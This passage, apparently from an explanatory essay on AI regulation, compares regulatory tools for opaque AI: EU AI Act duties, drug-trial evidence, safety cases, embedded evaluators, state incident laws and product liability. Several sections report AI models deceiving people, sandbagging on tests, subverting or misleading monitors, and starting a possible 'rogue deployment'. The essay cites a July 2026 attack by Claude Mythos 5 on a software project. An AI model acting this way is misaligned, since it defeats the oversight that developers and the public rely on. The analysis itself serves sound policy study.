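| Triage by neural network | Regulate | Regulate | Regulate |
| Frontier model | Regulate | Regulate | Regulate |

Regulating spam filters would achieve little, because although a filter may hide an important message, the user can look in the spam folder. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) observes that machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing online advertisements. A rule based on opacity alone would make regulators spend much of their time on programs like these.

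Both rules that depend on opacity could miss a dangerous triage table. If the table gave too few points for an unusual symptom of a heart attack, patients could die even though anyone could read it. The same table could pass the House of Lords committee's test, since its decisions can be fully explained and still be wrong. Possible harm is therefore the better test of whether to regulate at all.

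Opacity still matters when the hospital chooses between the two versions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the points table misses 40 seriously ill patients a year and the neural network normally misses 25. Banning the network would then delay treatment for 15 more patients a year. But suppose there is also a 10% chance each year that the network develops a hidden fault, perhaps after the hospital changes its equipment, and misses another 200 patients before anyone notices. The network would then miss an expected 45 patients a year, more than the table. If closer monitoring reveals the fault after only 50 additional patients are missed, the expected number falls to 30, and the network is better again. Zerilli and colleagues are right that a ban could lead to deaths, but the hospital needs evidence that it would find a fault quickly. Rudin would add that the hospital should first try to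 build a points table that misses only 25.

All three rules cover the frontier model, but they would have the regulator look at different things. AEI (2024), an American think tank, argues that precautionary frameworks suit models like ChatGPT poorly, and prefers regulating specific applications. This makes sense for many harms. One person may use a model to write a birthday message and another may use it to decide which patient to treat first, and only the second use needs a medical regulator. But the July 2026 attack happened during a test rather than in an approved application, so a regulator who looked only at applications would have had no reason to examine the model beforehand.

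## What regulators can require of opaque systems

The developer of a frontier model cannot fully explain how it works, so a regulator examining the model has to choose what to ask for. Governments already use six kinds of requirement for technologies that outsiders, or even the makers, do not understand. Most of the laws that apply these requirements to AI are very new.

| Requirement | How it deals with opacity | Example of a law | Status in early December 2026 |
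|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable design | Limits inherent opacity in sensitive uses | EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Proof of performance | Accepts inherent opacity and measures results | US drug law | In force since 1962 |
| Safety case or managed process | Makes the developer set out its reasoning | EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
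| Access for inspectors | Reduces secrecy and brings in expertise | EU AI Act, power to evaluate models | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Incident reports and published frameworks | Reduces secrecy about plans and failures | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| Liability with an easier burden of proof | Makes the manufacturer bear more of the cost of opacity | EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |

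### An understandable design

The EU's AI Act has a mild version of the requirement that people be able to follow how a system reaches its results. Under Article 13, developers of "high-risk" systems, such as programs that score loan applicants, mark exams or sort job applications, must make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, justifies such rules on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, so they may struggle to tell whether it treated a job applicant unfairly.

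Article 13 is much weaker than Rudin's proposal to ban black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Under Article 13, a bank could probably go on scoring applicants with a neural network if its staff received a list of the main factors behind each score. But that list could be wrong, a risk Rudin warns about in explanations added afterwards. A strict rule that barred inherently opaque systems from certain uses would avoid this problem, but for tasks that only neural networks can do, it would amount to a ban. It would also permit interpretable systems that give wrong results, such as a badly designed triage table.

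The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI, most of which were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, one reason was that the technical standards were late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. The law presumes that a company following a published standard complies, so until the rest appear, companies have to work out for themselves how transparent their systems must be.

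In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. The delay leaves open the hard question of how to measure whether a bank employee understands a score.

Some simpler transparency duties already apply. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot, and to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the mark. These duties help people recognise AI, but they do not require companies to explain how their systems work.

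### Proof of performance without a known mechanism

American drug law is the best-known example of approval based on results. From 1938, manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that the drug is effective, but manufacturers do not have to explain how it works.

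In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive the drug and which receive a placebo. This spreads age, diet and every other influence about evenly between the groups, including those nobody has thought of. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the drug is very probably the reason. The method works equally well whether or not pharmacologists understand the drug.

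Trials can reveal harm in the same way. The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 1999. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking the drug had little reason to blame it. In 2004 researchers compared the drug with a placebo in about 2,600 patients. Forty-six patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it that September. The comparison revealed the danger but not its cause. By then the drug had been on sale for five years and some 20 million Americans had taken it.

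Rarer harms are harder to catch before approval. If a drug seriously injures one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that a trial that gives it to 3,000 people will produce no such injury. If 2 million people later take the drug, it will injure about 200 of them. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of injuries after a drug goes on sale.

The FDA uses a similar approach for medical devices that contain AI. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 of them, 76% in radiology, according to Rost. Most do one narrow task, so reviewers can still measure how well they perform. A manufacturer that expects to update its device can submit a plan for making and testing the changes, and the FDA can approve the plan along with the device. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong but notes that it had not authorised any device based on generative AI, which produces text or images.

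Drug-style approval as a whole is a poor fit for general-purpose models. The pills in a trial are chemically the same as the pills in shops and behave the same whether or not someone is testing them, while a model may behave differently when tested. A drug also has a short list of approved uses, and most of the risk falls on the people who take it. A frontier model has no such list, its developer may replace it within months, and it can harm people who never used it, such as the maintainer of the software project that Claude Mythos 5 attacked in July 2026.

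Randomised trials can still test particular uses of the model. A hospital could give staff the model's advice on randomly chosen days and compare how many seriously ill patients they miss with and without it. The results would be good evidence about triage in that hospital, but weak evidence about whether the same model could help someone build a weapon.

### A safety case or managed process

When nobody can measure the result that matters, a regulator can ask the developer to argue that the system will achieve it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Engineers list everything that could cause harm, estimate how likely and severe each harm is, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is tolerable. They set out the evidence in a safety case. What counts as tolerable depends on what society will accept, so engineers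 cannot settle it alone. For example, people accept more risk from a military aircraft than from an airliner.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, divides them into four integrity levels. Traffic lights might need level 1, while the electronic flight controls of an airliner would need level 4. For systems that run continuously, level 4 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, a thousand times stricter than level 1. Tests can rarely confirm such a low rate, so the standard also requires more duplicated parts, more rigorous checks and tighter design limits at the higher levels. An inspector can verify that engineers took these steps, but not that the steps achieved the required rate.

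A safety case is useful for an opaque system because it shows a critic which claims matter. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, is examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the means of controlling them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the questions it will investigate:

- whether training rewards subversion;
- whether tests can provoke it;
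- whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models;
- whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The answers depend on one another. If a model can plan subversion without leaving readable signs, finding no signs in its records is only weak evidence that nothing happened. A regulator can see this without knowing how the model works, and can require the developer to first produce better evidence that it can detect subversion.

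Safety cases fail when the people writing them set out to confirm what they already believe. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed it, even though engineers could have inspected every pipe. He also found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. An AI developer that writes a safety case for its own model faces the same temptation, and outsiders can check less of the model than they could of an aircraft. A safety case also covers only the conditions its writers foresaw.

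The AI Act imposes comparable duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It must also keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

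A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to write a report justifying the release of each such model, much like a safety case. But signing does not give a company the presumption of compliance that following a formal standard would. The European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested a standard for these models by October 2026.

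### Access for inspectors

A developer's documents cover what it has chosen to write down. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a systemic risk.

Outside testers used to see little more than a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why this is inadequate. A model may do damage inside the company long before release, and it may detect that it is being tested. The danger also depends on things that testing the model can't show, such as whether the company's monitors cover everywhere the model runs.

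Testers also had limited freedom to publish. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with testers. They needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and their findings about unreleased models counted as OpenAI's confidential information.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, obtained better terms for a pilot in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could not veto its final report, but any of them could have withdrawn beforehand without the public knowing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its conclusions. An inspector that depends on a company's permission can lose access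 by annoying the company, which is a good reason to require access by law.

#### The arrangements of October and November 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would have "employee-like access". The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so outsiders would examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions.

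A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The terms vary a good deal.

| Assessor and company | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six people; Anthropic can redact but not block reports |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports, which OpenAI can ask to redact |
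| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards success at tasks | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The model's internal computations during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

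Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will study at least one model that only OpenAI uses but may not publish results about it. They can report which requests for access OpenAI refused. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers will see them.

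Under an unusual restriction, Apollo Research can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which is fair because Goodfire's main audience is the company it is assessing.

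#### What the first inspection produced

METR's first results from the new arrangement show the value and limits of such access. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because a developer whose models help improve their successors may advance faster than its safety work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself, and an inspector that publishes such a disagreement is more useful than one that only endorses the company's view.

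However, readers cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to describe in general terms what was missing. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement, though it no longer has to rely on Anthropic's alone.

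Much of the redacted evidence the inspectors saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain what to make of it. Giving inspectors access deals well with secrecy, and it narrows the expertise gap because trained people examine the evidence. It does not remove inherent opacity, because the company cannot tell inspectors what it does not know.

### Incident reports and published frameworks

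California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All covered companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids companies from making false statements about catastrophic risk.

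New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act shortens the time for reporting an incident to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028.

These laws provide more information about developers than about their models. Readers of a published framework learn which tests the company intends to run and who decides whether to release a model, but not why the model behaves as it does. Publication still reduces secrecy. If Boeing had been required to publish its rules for testing flight software, outsiders could have asked whether it had followed them for MCAS.

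A company that writes its own framework has a reason to promise little, because it breaks the law if it does less than it promised. A cautious lawyer might replace "we will not release a model that fails this test" with "we will consider the results of this test". An auditor who checked only whether the company kept its promises would approve the weaker version.

Incident reports are most useful when they describe near misses, because people can then act before anyone is hurt. But California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require that harm has already happened. The other is a model deceiving its own developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project would probably not have counted as any of the four, because nobody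 was injured and the model deceived an outside maintainer rather than its developer. The public learned the details because the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic chose to publish them.

### Liability that shifts the burden of proof

Courts can also make a company pay for harm after it happens, but the injured person usually has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* examines how hard this is for AI products, using cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools as examples. It generously assumes that the company hands over its documentation, training data and logs, but even then an expert could struggle to prove the case. The paper discusses remedies such as reversing the burden of proof, or letting a court presume a fact unless the company disproves it.

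The EU has adopted the second remedy in its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces a 1985 law and explicitly covers software and AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date.

If a delivery drone falls on a pedestrian, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the drone was defective. It also presumes a defect if the drone broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the pedestrian only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes that defect or link, and the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise. English courts applied nearly the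 opposite presumption to Horizon, that computers work properly.

How much this helps may depend on the country. In Germany, a judge normally has to be convinced that a claim is true, so proving that something is "likely" should be noticeably easier. In Ireland, a claimant in a civil case already only has to show that a fact is more likely than not.

The directive has gaps that matter for opaque systems. It covers deaths, injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not a loan that a program wrongly refused or the false debts that Horizon created. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The developer of a neural network might argue that the network's inherent opacity made the fault undiscoverable. A court should be sceptical if ordinary black-box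 testing would have revealed the fault, but the defence could succeed if the fault was rare.

Liability, like pressure from investors, is weakest for the largest harms, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. A company worth $50 billion might have a model with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be $5 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss would be at most $50 million. A safeguard that removed the danger for $100 million a year would prevent 50 times that much expected damage, but it would cost shareholders more than it saved them.

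### The six requirements applied to one frontier model

Requiring general-purpose AI models to have an understandable design would keep them off the market. The EU's AI Act does not require this of the models themselves. But once its high-risk rules apply, a company that builds such a model into a credit-scoring system will have to make that system's output interpretable.

#### Frequent harms

The other five requirements work well for harms that happen often, even if nobody can explain the model's answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that people ask the model 10 million medical questions a week and that one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, which makes 1,000 dangerous answers a week. If doctors check a random sample of 100,000 answers, they will find about ten dangerous ones. The true rate is then very likely to be between one in 5,000 and one in 21,000. The developer can change the model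 and take another sample to see whether the rate has fallen. Hospitals can also report injuries, and patients can sue.

#### A single catastrophe

Suppose instead that the model could help someone release a dangerous virus, or could covertly disable the systems that monitor it. Regulators would have no series of cases to count, and the limits of failure-free testing imply that no practical number of harmless conversations could rule out such an event, so other kinds of evidence become important.

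| Evidence | For frequent harms | For a single catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Trials and random checks | Strong | Weak, because there are no events to count |
| Incident reports | Strong once reports accumulate | Useful only for near misses |
| Lawsuits | Compensate people and put pressure on the company | Too late, and the damage may exceed the company's assets |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Of little use | Strong if the model clearly lacks the ability |
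| Inspection of training and internal use | Helps to find causes | Can provide a warning before release |
| Safety case | Useful for organising the evidence | Shows which essential claim lacks support |

Tests of ability have an advantage over tests of behaviour. If skilled people try hard to get a model to design a virus and it cannot, they do not need to predict how it would behave if it were able to. But a model might perform badly on purpose when it recognises the test, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025, OpenAI gave some outside testers access to its models' reasoning text so that they could look for signs of sandbagging.

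METR's reassuring conclusions in 2026 depended partly on such limits of ability. METR judged that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. It expected them to become substantially better at this within months. As a model becomes more capable, its developer can no longer rely on the argument that it cannot cause a disaster, and has to show either that the model would not try or that the safeguards would stop it. The first claim depends on the model's hidden workings, and so does the second, in part, if the safeguards include monitors that the model could mislead.

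#### Limits on capability, access and scale

If the developer cannot support either claim, a regulator can still reduce the possible harm by requiring limits on the model. Developers can limit its abilities by leaving dangerous material, such as detailed virology, out of the training data, or by not training a more capable model yet. They can also limit who uses it and what it can reach, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it stopped leaving internet access on during hacking tests. They can release it slowly, so that any common harm appears while few people are exposed.

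Limits on a model's release have to suit the danger. Slow release helps with harm that many users experience, but it does little if a single misuse is enough for a catastrophe. Suppose one user in 10 million would use the model to cause a disaster and would succeed. Among 100 million users there would be about ten such people, and a rollout that reached everyone within a year would only delay them. If the developer gave only 5,000 scientists access to the dangerous abilities, the chance that the group included such a person would be about one in 2,000, before any background checks. However, honest researchers outside the group may lose a useful tool.

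The laws differ on whether regulators can impose such limits. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine one that refuses. The three American state laws mainly require publication and reporting. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which closely follows California's law, dropped that ban.

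A regulator with the power to impose limits also needs to know when to use it. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether the July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, even though they had much of the same evidence. If the developer decides alone, it can settle such doubts in its own favour. A law could instead impose a limit automatically when an independent inspector finds that a model has plausibly crossed a threshold, and let the developer argue for lifting it. For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, an unnecessary limit would mostly cause delay. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the inspector has to decide before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.
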